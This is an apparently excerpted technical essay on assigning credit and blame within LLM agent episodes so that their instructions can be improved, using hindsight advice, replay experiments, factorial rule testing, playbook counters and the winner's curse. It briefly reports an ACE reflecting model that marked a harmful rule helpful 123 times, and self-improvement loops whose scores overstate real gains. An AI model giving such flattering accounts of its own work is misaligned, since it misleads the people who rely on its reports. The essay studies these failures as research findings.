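| 6 | It tells Mei, who then asks to return the bottle | 0.05 | −0.65 |
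| 7 | It tries the return, which the order no longer allows | 0 | −0.05 |
| 8–15 | It apologizes, offers alternatives and says goodbye | 0 | 0 |

The changes in the forecast are rough temporal-difference errors. The largest is at step 6, where the agent only reported what it had done. The mistake was at step 5, but the model had no information about the bottle yet. The forecast drops when the model receives information that points to a worse outcome, which can be some time after the mistake.

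A model that has the whole record can avoid this problem. Retrospective in-context learning (RICL) uses hindsight at every step:

1. Give a model the record from that step to the end, including the reward, and ask it for advice on what to do at that step.
2. Add the advice to the agent's prompt and put the agent back in the same situation.
3. Compare the probability of each possible action with and without the advice.

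If $\pi$ is the agent's original policy and $\pi'$ is its policy with the advice, the estimated advantage of action $a$ is

$$A(a) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)} + c\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $c$ is the same for every action at that step.

Suppose that at step 5 the agent is equally likely to exchange the items immediately or to ask what else Mei wants. The advice to ask first changes these probabilities to 10% and 90%. The log ratios are $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$ for the exchange and $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ for the question. Step 5 stands out from step 2, where the agent looks up the order, because the advice changes almost nothing there and the ratios stay near zero.

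The optimizer model can use the advice even when the agent's provider doesn't supply probabilities. It might add a rule to "collect all the customer's requests before changing an order", but it needs to leave out the details about Mei, because advice tied to one episode may be useless in the next. *BenchTrace* (2026) describes a reflection on a text game that recorded specific rooms, directions and causes of death, which no longer applied once the situation changed.

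The RICL paper proves that, for any two policies, some reward function makes the log ratio proportional to an advantage. This holds even when the advice is bad, because bad advice corresponds to a different reward function. The evidence that the method works therefore has to come from its experiments. In a game where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door, RICL estimated advantages from about 10 attempts as accurately as plain averaging did from about 1,000. Part of this gain probably comes from the model already knowing that keys open doors.

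In another test, agents chose the expert's action 7.2% more often when they used the advice on the attempt it came from than on a different one. Rewriting an instruction is harder because the advice has to help with future customers.

RICL's estimates can also be used to train an agent's weights, which worked even when 30% of the feedback was wrong. The paper attributes this to a limit on how far each update can move the policy, but a text edit has no such built-in limit.

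Lin and colleagues tested turn-by-turn criticism on a database task in which users reveal their request in pieces. Across five agent models, average accuracy was 33.3% with the original instruction, 38.8% with criticism of whole conversations, and 40.8% with turn-by-turn criticism. Adding earlier instructions and their criticisms to the rewriting model's input raised accuracy to 47.7%, so this history helped more than criticizing each turn separately. When users gave the full request at once, accuracy was 74.3%.

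### How often the blame is right

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, measures how well models identify the step responsible for a failure. It contains failed runs by teams of language-model agents, each labeled with the earliest step whose error caused the wrong answer. The runs average nine steps in one part of the benchmark and 29 in the other. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best early accuracy at identifying the step was about 14%.

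Readers have improved since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted newer models directly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network on the internal activity of a frozen model as it processed nearly 1,500 failed records and about 1,000 successful ones. The table gives the percentage of records in which each method named the labeled step:

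| Method | Tested by | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Jin and colleagues | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | Jin and colleagues | 32 | 19 |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | 45 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 51 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52 | 36 |

The two teams used different sets of records. Zheng and colleagues' percentages match 33 correct answers out of 63 for GPT-5.6 Terra on short records and 11 out of 28 for Claude Opus 4.8 on long ones. With so few records, the order of the top models could easily be luck. But even these models miss the labeled step about half the time on short records and more often on long ones.

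Models may contain more information about the mistake than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the decisive step in 48% of the short records, while the best prompting method found it in 14%. However, the classifier learned from labeled failures, so some of its advantage may come from patterns in where mistakes usually occur. It also requires access to the model's internals.

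Models find the decisive error much more often in failures that researchers create deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of these, each made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. ReCast found the error 91% of the time after training on other examples from the same collection, and GPT-5.6 Luna found it 64% of the time without such training. Random guessing finds it 26% of the time, so the records probably offer few candidates. A planted error may also be easier to recognize than an agent's own mistake, which seemed reasonable to a similar model at the time. The results on Who&When are probably a better guide for Mei's shop.

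A reader that is right 40% of the time can still be useful across many episodes. If ten failures share one cause and the reader's errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of identifying that cause in at least three of them. If its wrong answers are scattered, the true cause will probably be its most common answer. Collecting more answers won't help if the reader consistently picks the step where the trouble became visible, as happened when the forecasts pointed to step 6.

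A pattern in the failures can also come from the choice of tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined how malicious content reached agents in a safety benchmark. Responses from online services carried it in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the labeled task pairs, so their high share of successful attacks is not evidence that they are especially dangerous.

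### Lessons from luck

All these readers start from an outcome, so they may draw a lesson from a result that was due to luck. The weekly reflections in the ATLAS trading experiment had the same risk.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured the problem directly with 256 invented tasks, each offering two tools that differed only in reliability. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent used one of the tools, and the experiment assigned a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model saw the full reliability record, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

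After the better tool failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had a lesson drawn from that failure, but only 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. All of them had the statistics needed to reject the bad advice, and the better tool was still the better choice even counting the new failure.

When the record stated that failures were independent, a failure shifted choices toward the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points more with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. Without that statement, the difference was 18.1 points, but some of those choices may not be errors, because a model could reasonably suspect a continuing fault.

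Chance outcomes shifted the later choices of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and three other models by up to 35 points. The effect was below 10 points for three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These model-by-model results are exploratory. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lessons had almost no measurable effect, perhaps because the record clearly showed that the other tool was better. An owner whose trader has no table of true success rates may not get the same protection.

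When Nakayashiki added three sentences to the request for a lesson, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, the rate of worse choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same request after successes and failures, with an option to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither remedy met the experiment's preset standard for every affected model. Even so, an optimizer model's brief should allow it to leave the instruction unchanged, since this option is easy to add.

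### Two worlds with the same record

Zhang proves that a text record may not show whether a step helped or hurt. The proof uses two worlds that produce identical records but in which the same action has opposite effects.

Suppose that half the shop's customers carry a flag that the agent's software can see but the transcript omits. The software makes the agent offer a refund to every flagged customer and a replacement to everyone else. All the customers accept, so every conversation gets a reward of 1. The two worlds differ only in how the customers would have reacted to the other offer:

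| Customers | Offer made | Recorded reward | Reward for the other offer, world A | Reward for the other offer, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged half | Refund | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unflagged half | Replacement | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The effect of offering a refund is the reward with a refund minus the reward with a replacement. In world A it is $1 - 0 = 1$ for flagged customers and $1 - 1 = 0$ for the others, so the average is

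$$\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0) = +\tfrac12.$$

In world B it is $1 - 1 = 0$ for flagged customers and $0 - 1 = -1$ for the others:

$$\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(-1) = -\tfrac12.$$

In both worlds, half the transcripts show an accepted refund and half show an accepted replacement, so collecting more transcripts would not help tell the worlds apart. A model's general knowledge of shoppers might suggest an answer, but the transcripts provide no way to correct a wrong one.

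Adding the flag to the transcript wouldn't be enough either, because no flagged customer ever gets a replacement. Zhang's conditions for estimating an effect from ordinary records are that both actions occur in each kind of situation and that the choice between them is unrelated to anything else that affects the result. When the records don't meet these conditions, someone has to try the other action.

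### Changing the step

To test step 5 of Mei's conversation, the developer restores everything to the moment before it. In one branch, the agent exchanges the bed and chair, as before. In the other, it asks what else she wants. The developer continues each branch to the end many times and compares the average rewards. For the original action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta = E[R \mid z, a] - E[R \mid z, a'],$$

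where $R$ is the final reward and $z$ is the complete state before the step. Zhang proves that the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both start from the same state, both actions are possible there, and everything afterward follows the same rules. These rules include the agent's policy, the stopping point, the grader and the way random events occur.

A step's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that asking first leads to success 80% of the time, while the immediate exchange always fails. The exchange has an effect of −0.8 compared with asking. If the agent is instead allowed to choose again, it asks half the time and so succeeds 40% of the time. Compared with that, the exchange has an effect of −0.4. Both figures are correct, so the developer has to state which comparison they made.

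Both branches have to be new runs, because the original failure isn't a fair comparison. If the developer rewords a harmless message at step 2 and continues from there, the agent may happen to ask the right question at step 5 this time. About 40% of these runs will succeed, and the rewording will appear to be the reason. The ReplayRCA method avoids this error by pairing every changed action with a repeat of the original one, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

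Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. Suppose an agent sends a wrong refund only because it misread the order at step 2 and skipped a check at step 6. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing them separately would give each the full blame. Shah's method can divide the blame with Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting a step over every sequence in which the steps could be corrected. Whichever of the two is corrected first gets all the blame in that sequence, so each gets half on average.

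With 20 steps there are about a million combinations of corrected and uncorrected steps, so Shah samples some of them. In a test with two interacting steps and one irrelevant one, the method assigned credit of 0.44 and 0.45 to the interacting steps and about 0 to the irrelevant one. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated the method only on artificial systems with known causes.

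Experiments of this kind can also measure how much early work affects later success. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. Agents that continued from their own earlier code fixed 36.5% of the bugs, compared with 58.9% for agents that started each bug from a corrected copy of the code.

### Restoring the state

Giving the agent the first four steps of the transcript again is easy, but it doesn't undo anything in the shop's database. The bed and chair would already have been exchanged, so the agent would ask the right question, Mei would mention the bottle, and the return would still fail. The developer would wrongly conclude that step 5 didn't matter.

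Editing the transcript alone causes a similar problem. If the edited transcript shows that the agent asked first but the database shows a completed exchange, the new run starts from a situation that couldn't have occurred. The developer has to restore the environment from a saved copy or rebuild it by repeating every earlier action. Zhang adds that feeding text back into a model does not restore its exact internal state, including its random-number generator. Repeating the same branch several times shows how much the results vary because of the procedure itself.

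A saved copy of an environment can omit information that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and had a fixed program continue from them. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved file lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

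A developer who checked only that the copies agreed with one another would have missed the problem, so at least one copy has to be compared with the original run. This experiment doesn't show how often such errors would mislead someone looking for a decisive step, because the final grades never differed and no language model took part.

Whether to repeat the random events depends on the purpose. To find out what would have happened in this particular conversation, the developer needs the same tool failures as before. To estimate the average effect of a decision, the developer should draw new failures from the same distribution for each continuation, because otherwise every continuation would include the same failures.

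### What re-running costs

By the sample-size formula used for comparing instructions, detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% takes about 94 continuations per branch. (The earlier table rounds 94.08 up to 95.) Testing every step of a 20-step episode this way takes

$$94 \times 2 \times 20 = 3{,}760$$

continuations, to explain one failure. Even that is too few for a reliable search. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one harmless step will appear to matter. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate near 5% means testing each step at the 0.25% level, which raises the total to about 7,200.

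Very large effects take far fewer continuations to detect. If the exchange at step 5 always fails and asking first succeeds 80% of the time, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, detects the difference about 85% of the time with seven continuations per branch. Most of the computation goes to testing steps that made little or no difference.

Reading can narrow the search. On one set of failures by agent teams, ReCast's first choice matched the labeled step 36% of the time, and its top five included it 78% of the time. Testing five steps instead of 20 reduces the number of continuations from 3,760 to 940, but misses the labeled step in the other 22% of episodes. Five random choices could also include the labeled step up to about 60% of the time on those records.

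If the chance of success falls sharply once and never recovers, the developer can instead find the mistake by repeatedly halving the range of steps it could be in. In Mei's 15-step conversation, all seven continuations from the state after step 8 fail, so the mistake came at or before step 8. Some of the seven from after step 4 succeed, but all those from after steps 6 and 5 fail, so the mistake is at step 5. The search takes 28 continuations. If the chance of success after step 4 is 40%, there is about a 3% chance that all seven runs from there would fail, and the search would wrongly place the mistake at or before step 4. An episode with several smaller mistakes would be harder to search this way.

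The shop could also check the reader by re-running a sample of failures and measuring how often the reader picks a step that changes the outcome. It could then decide how far to trust the reader on the rest. *AgenTracer* uses replay and deliberately inserted faults to label failures, then trains a small model on them. That model beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18%, but in Jin and colleagues' comparison its accuracy was only 37% on short records and 21% on long ones.

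### Customers and markets that can't go back

All of this works best in simulation. A simulated customer is usually another language model, so the developer can restore it by giving it the same brief and conversation. The developer can't restore the real Mei, because she remembers what the agent told her and a refund may already have reached her bank. The shop can still test the decision on new customers. The software could choose at random whether the agent asks about other requests before changing an order, which meets Zhang's conditions for learning from records. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take about 188 such conversations, or at least two days at the shop's usual rate. The result would apply to customers in general and wouldn't show whether step 5 caused Mei's failure.

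The trader's owner can rerun it only on recorded prices, not in a live market. Suppose the owner restarts from the trading day before Nvidia's 17% fall, reduces the holding, and replays the next day 94 times. The model may choose differently in each run, but Nvidia falls in all of them, so the smaller holding always loses less. The runs reliably show that holding less Nvidia would have reduced the loss that day, but they can't show whether it was a good decision given the information available beforehand. More runs over the same prices wouldn't help.

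## Finding which part of the instruction mattered

Even when the developer knows that step 5 ruined Mei's conversation, the optimizer model still has to change the right sentence in the instruction. All the rules apply at once, so an outcome reflects their combined effect, as it did for Kim and colleagues' revised trading instruction.

### Ten rules and one score

Suppose the shop agent's guidelines contain ten rules, and the developer can afford $N$ simulated conversations whose outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$. The obvious experiment removes one rule at a time. It needs 11 versions of the instruction: the full one, and ten that each lack one rule. Each version gets $N/11$ conversations, so its average score has variance $11\sigma^2/N$. The estimated effect of a rule is the difference between two of these averages, which has variance

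$$\frac{11\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{11\sigma^2}{N} = \frac{22\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Most of the conversations in this experiment provide information about only one rule. A factorial design varies all the rules at once. Before each conversation, a program flips a coin for every rule and includes or omits it accordingly. About half the conversations then contain any given rule, and the variance of its estimated effect is

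$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The other nine rules also vary, but the coin flips make them about equally common on both sides of the comparison. A fixed list of combinations can make this balance exact.

If half the conversations succeed, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. With 1,100 conversations, the standard error of a rule's effect is 7.1 percentage points when the developer removes one rule at a time and 3.0 points with the factorial design. Detecting a 10-point effect at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before requires 4,312 conversations with removal and 784 with the factorial design. Giving the full instruction a larger share of the conversations would reduce the variance in the removal experiment, but only to about $17\sigma^2/N$.

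Comparing two instructions that differ by 10 points takes about 770 conversations, and the factorial design can test ten rules with roughly the same number. It can also test a proposed eleventh rule by randomly including it in about half the conversations, which is useful when the fault is a missing sentence. The developer should keep some text in every conversation, though, since a shop can't drop its refund policy from half of them.

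The trader would still need about 12,500 days to detect a rule that adds 0.1% a day to returns. Comparing many paper portfolios run on the same days, each with a different set of rules, would cancel the market movements they share, but a rule could still get credit for a lucky month.

### When rules depend on one another

Removing a rule measures its effect when all the others are present. The factorial design measures its average effect over random sets of the others. The two answers agree if the rules don't interact, but when they do, both can mislead. Here are three invented patterns for a pair of rules, A and B, with effects in percentage points:

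| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of each rule, by removal | Effect of each rule, by factorial design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule is enough | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | +10 |
| They work only together | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | +20 | +10 |
| They clash | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 | 0 |

The first pattern could arise if A tells the agent to ask for all requests at the start, and B tells it to ask just before changing an order. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so a developer might delete both and lose 20 points. The second pattern could arise if A requires confirmation of restricted actions and B lists those actions. Removing either one loses the full 20 points, so crediting each rule with that loss counts the same gain twice.

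The factorial estimates are identical in these two cases, although deleting one rule has no effect in the first and lowers the score by 20 points in the second. In the third case, customers might lose patience and leave if they hear the same question twice. The best instruction then contains exactly one of the two rules, although the removal results favor deleting both and the factorial estimates suggest that neither matters.

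The factorial data do contain the information needed to tell these patterns apart. The interaction is

$$\text{both} - \text{A only} - \text{B only} + \text{neither},$$

which gives −20, +20 and −40 points. Each of the four averages uses only a quarter of the conversations, so the variance is $16\sigma^2/N$, four times that of a single rule's effect. Ten rules also form 45 pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if no rules interacted. One-at-a-time removal can't estimate interactions at all, because no conversation lacks two rules.

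When there are only two parts to test, it is easy to try every combination. *RPMS* (2026) did this on ALFWorld's household tasks by switching a set of rules and a memory of past experience on and off separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rules alone raised success by 14.9 points, and both parts together raised it by 23.9, so memory added 9 points when the rules were present. Testing memory alone is necessary to show whether it would add the same 9 points without the rules.

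### Counting helpful and harmful uses

Many systems skip these experiments and keep a tally while the agent works. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives every entry in ACE's playbook an identifier and two counters, which record how often a model has marked the entry as helpful or harmful. Because the entries are separate, the system can edit one without rewriting the rest.

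ACE raised the average AppWorld score of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. Separate editing accounted for much of the improvement. On the normal-difficulty tasks, the average rose from 53.3% to 70.3% with separate edits, but only to 56.9% when the model rewrote the whole playbook each time. Other tests removed the reflecting model and the repeated passes over training tasks, but none of the tests isolates the value of the counters.

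The marks also depend on the feedback available to the model. On FiNER, a task of labeling financial terms, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without the correct answers.

Even accurate feedback can produce misleading counts, because some rules apply mostly to easy tasks. Suppose the shop marks a rule as helpful each time it applies in a successful conversation and harmful each time it applies in a failed one. A rule about abbreviating street names applies only to address changes, which succeed 90% of the time with or without it. After 100 address changes, it has 90 helpful marks and 10 harmful ones. A rule to collect all requests before changing an order applies to exchanges, where it raises success from 20% to 50%. After 100 exchanges, it has 50 marks of each kind, so it looks much worse than the street-name rule, which has no effect on success.

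Leaving rules out at random corrects this. Suppose the program omits each rule from a random half of the conversations. Address changes succeed 90% of the time with or without the street-name rule, so that rule has no effect. Exchanges succeed 50% of the time with the other rule and 20% without it, so that rule gets credit for 30 percentage points. Because the omissions don't depend on the difficulty of the task, easy requests don't favor either half. But this method requires conversations without the rule. ACE normally gives the agent its entire playbook every time, so its record contains no such comparison.

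### A running value for each lesson

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, replace the two counters with one number. Their system stores each past experience with a description of the task and an estimate of the experience's value. For a new task, it finds the 5 or 10 experiences with the most similar task descriptions. It then gives the agent the 3 or 5 that rank highest on an equal mix of similarity and value. After the task, it updates the value $Q$ of every experience it supplied:

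$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.3\,(r - Q),$$

where $r$ is the reward. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, an experience that starts at 0 rises to 0.3 after one success and 0.51 after two. A failure then drops it to 0.06. This is an exponential average with a weight of 0.3 on the newest result, so it is about as noisy as a plain average of the last five or six uses.

After ten passes over the tasks in five benchmarks, MemRL averaged a success rate of 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for MemP, the strongest alternative memory system, and 63.1% with no memory. Choosing experiences by similarity alone also did worse than the equal mix. The values evidently help the system choose, at least among experiences from similar tasks.

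An experience's value is still poor evidence that the experience helped. All the experiences in a prompt share one reward, so two that start with the same value and always appear together will keep the same value, even if only one is useful. The value is also an average over the tasks the experience was retrieved for, so experiences retrieved for easy tasks tend to have higher values. Comparing an experience only with others from similar tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

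Success rates rose from 21.5% for the experiences with the lowest values to 88.1% for those with the highest. The values therefore predict success, as Zhang and colleagues claim, but so would a number that measured only how easy the tasks were. About 12% of the experiences with the highest values came from failed attempts, which the team attributes to useful lessons in near misses. Some of these experiences may be useful, but a useless one could get an equally high value if the system retrieved it only for easy tasks. The team acknowledges that credit is ambiguous when several experiences share a reward, and suggests Shapley values as a possible remedy.

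### Testing a playbook by random omission

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ACE's marks with the measured effects of its lessons. One AppWorld playbook had a rule to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal" as the answer when ending a task. Many tasks expect no answer, but the agent gave one on 69% of those tasks when the prompt contained the group of lessons with this rule, and on 37.5% when it didn't. Including the group lowered the success rate by an estimated 31.8 points.

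ACE's reflecting model had marked the rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. Every task ends with the same call, so the model could mark the rule helpful each time. The model received only whether the task had passed, and had to guess the grader's criteria. When it received the result of each test, it wrote no such rule.

Pham and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Sort the lessons into eight blocks with similar content.
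2. On each practice task, include or omit every block with equal probability.
3. Fit a regression that estimates each block's effect on success, with a separate baseline for each task to account for difficulty.
4. Keep the blocks with positive estimates, starting with the largest, until they fill 40% of the original playbook's length.

The full method does this for three playbooks, which ACE writes from the same tasks in different orders. It then scores the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and an empty one on fresh practice tasks, and uses the one that scores highest.

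The blocks are necessary because single lessons usually have small effects. With the 684 practice episodes used on AppWorld, the standard error of an effect is as high as 3.8 points, so a lesson worth one or two points would be indistinguishable from noise. However, removing a harmful block also removes any good lessons in it.

The team tested three open-weight models with ACE in 11 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback. These were the average success rates:

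| What the agent reads | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 |
| Up to 40%, chosen at random | 50.9 |
| Up to 40%, chosen by ACE's marks | 50.9 |
| Up to 40%, chosen by measured effect | 61.9 |
| Full method, with three playbooks | 67.2 |

Choosing blocks by their marks was no better than choosing at random. Across 81 blocks, the marks and the measured effects had a rank correlation of only 0.21. The marks were sometimes right, as with one harmful block on WebShop that had 586 harmful marks and 133 helpful ones.

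Much of the full method's advantage came from having several playbooks to choose from. Picking the best of the three whole playbooks, or none, scored 66.1. Measuring blocks helped more when the playbooks grew for up to ten passes over the training tasks, where the full method scored 3.1 points higher on average than picking a whole playbook or none. Measuring blocks gave no benefit with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that rewrites its entire text at each update. The shortened playbooks scored 61.1 and the whole ones 61.3, perhaps because lessons written together are harder to separate.

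Interactions between blocks also affected the results. With one model on ALFWorld, keeping every block with a positive estimate scored 75.9, while keeping only the best blocks within the 40% limit scored 83.1. Pham and colleagues attribute the loss to small positive effects that didn't add up when the blocks were combined. In another test, they pooled the lessons from three playbooks and selected among them. In one AppWorld setting, the selected lessons did worse than no playbook, although one of the three playbooks had worked well by itself.

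The measurements also require a reliable measure of the outcome. When the team replaced task success with a model's judgment of whether the agent had met its goal, the method failed in two AppWorld settings with every judging prompt they tried.

A developer who already has credits for each rule can test them by shuffling. *CausalEvo* (2026), a method for agents that handle health tasks, did this with six credits, assigning them to the wrong rules before the system chose its next edits. The agent answered 17 of 24 test cases correctly with the real credits and 15 with the shuffled ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +25 percentage points, so the test is too small to show whether the real credits helped. The design is still good, because if shuffled credits work just as well, the improvement must come from something else in the loop.

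Another way to test credits is to break one component deliberately. *HiMPO* (2026), which assigns credit to the notes an agent writes to memory, includes such tests. Corrupting a tool should result in little blame for the notes, while deleting a necessary fact from memory should result in credit that points to the note that contained it.

### Several agents with separate instructions

Some systems divide the work among several agents. The shop might have one agent that talks to the customer, another that looks up orders, and a third that checks changes against policy. When a conversation fails, the optimizer model then has three instructions to examine.

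Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, assign credit to both roles and rounds. In their systems, agents discuss a question over several rounds, and an aggregator summarizes each round for the next one. A critic model gives each agent's message a score $q$. A judge that sees all the messages gives a second score, $p$, for the agent's contribution to the group. For role $i$, the credit over $R$ rounds is

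$$C_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\big[\lambda\, q_{i,t} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{i,t}\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the scores. A round's credit is the critic's score for its summary. The optimizer rewrites the prompts of the weakest roles while the aggregators stay fixed, then rewrites the weakest aggregators while the roles stay fixed.

In the experiments, the system rewrote the two roles with the worst final answers. It updated an aggregator's credit only when the aggregator was wrong and at least one agent was right, so that the aggregator wasn't blamed when no agent had the right answer.

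The team tested three small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using two discussion formats. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations, and the average gain across all 24 was about 2.9 points. The method beat a general prompt optimizer, MIPRO, in 18 combinations, with an average lead of about 1.1 points. Accuracy fell in three combinations for Llama 3 8B and one for Qwen2.5 7B, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. Gemma 7B often started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Answers that the grading program couldn't read counted as wrong, so some of Gemma's improvement may have come from better formatting.

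Rewriting both roles and aggregators worked better than rewriting either alone, so both kinds of prompt are worth improving. The team also limited rewriting to one round at a time and found that early rounds often caused the most trouble. Neither comparison involved removing or replacing a role to check whether its credit was right. Rewriting two randomly chosen roles with the same effort would be a simple test of whether the credits identify good targets.

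*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit with a critic model that reads the whole episode and describes in writing how each agent helped or hurt the result. Another model turns each description into a suggested edit, and the system combines the suggestions from several episodes before rewriting that agent's instruction. After five rounds of revision, LangMARL scored 60.2 on HotpotQA and 73.2 on the HumanEval coding test, compared with 59.1 and 70.1 for Reflexion.

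The lead was larger in Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons must rise and fall together to move a ball. With 20 pistons, LangMARL earned an average reward of 22.9, compared with 14.3 for the best alternative, TextGrad. Replacing the individual credits with one shared result lowered performance and made learning less stable. Separate feedback seems to help, but the critic could give each agent useful advice and still be wrong about which one caused a failure. If the critic attributes a trapped ball to one piston, a researcher could check by restoring the game, changing only that piston's move and playing on. The ablation removed all the individual credits at once, so it didn't test whether any one of them was correct.

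*From Interaction Trajectories to Prompt Rules* assigns credit both across agents and to individual rules. Its method, TRUCE, links the outcome to informative parts of an episode, then uses those links to edit single rules in the agents' prompts. It combines evidence across tasks and leaves the agents' roles unchanged. The paper reports better performance and efficiency than competing methods on several benchmarks. But TRUCE infers these links from the record of the episode. Testing a rule directly would require running the agents with and without it.

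The shop could test its three instructions the way it tested the ten rules. For each simulated conversation, a program would flip a separate coin for each agent to choose its old or new instruction. The variance of each instruction's estimated effect would again be $4\sigma^2/N$, compared with $8\sigma^2/N$ if the shop tested the old set against three versions that each changed one instruction. The developer should also check how the new instructions work in combination. If the new lookup instruction changes how the agent reports an order, and only the new policy instruction explains that format, either revision could look harmful without the other.

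## Choosing between instructions on noisy scores

At the end of each round, the improvement loop keeps the old instruction, switches to the new one, or tests both further. Most loops keep whichever scored higher. This favors instructions whose scores were raised by noise, and the effect tends to grow with the number of candidates compared.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the optimizer model writes ten versions of the shop agent's guidelines, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time with each. The developer tries each version in ten simulated conversations. The highest of the ten scores will average about 64%, which is 24 points above the true success rate. In fresh conversations, the winning version will average 40%. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse.

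If one version of the instruction truly succeeds 50% of the time and the other nine succeed 40% of the time, the better one gets the top score only about 23% of the time. More testing helps, but slowly. If all ten versions truly succeed 40% of the time, the top score still averages 47.5% after 100 conversations each and 42.4% after 1,000.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the error. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates and $e$ the random error in each score. The best of $K$ candidates then looks better than it is by an average of

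$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.54 for ten. In the shop example, $s$ is 0 and $e$ is 15.5 points, which gives 24 points. If the true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would still look 20 points too good, and only 29% of its lead over the average candidate would be real.

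Hu and Tang also measured the error in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round compared four rewrites with the current instruction on the same set of selection tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the models sorted bank customers' requests, the apparent gain in the 16-task loops was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

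GEPA's validation scores had the same problem. With 16 validation tasks, they rose 38.8 points on sorting questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. On the bank requests, they rose 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 validation tasks, so a small validation set can exaggerate progress without reducing it.

One low-effort remedy is to score the original and current instructions on tasks that the loop never uses for selection. In Hu and Tang's runs, using 64 such tasks meant that the reported gain was no longer exaggerated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

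*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate check called SIREN. It freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate set of tasks in two. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure their performance, then averages the results over many splits. But the settings in the paper's main experiments give high scorers only slightly more weight than low scorers, so the result estimates the performance of a nearly random pick from the shortlist. A developer who plans to deploy the top scorer should use a setting that favors high scores more strongly.

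### Testing on the same tasks and days

Giving both instructions the same tasks removes much of the noise, because an easy batch helps both equally. Let $D$ be the difference between their results on one task or day. If each result has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

At the same significance level and power as before, detecting a true difference $\delta$ takes

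$$n = \frac{7.84\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

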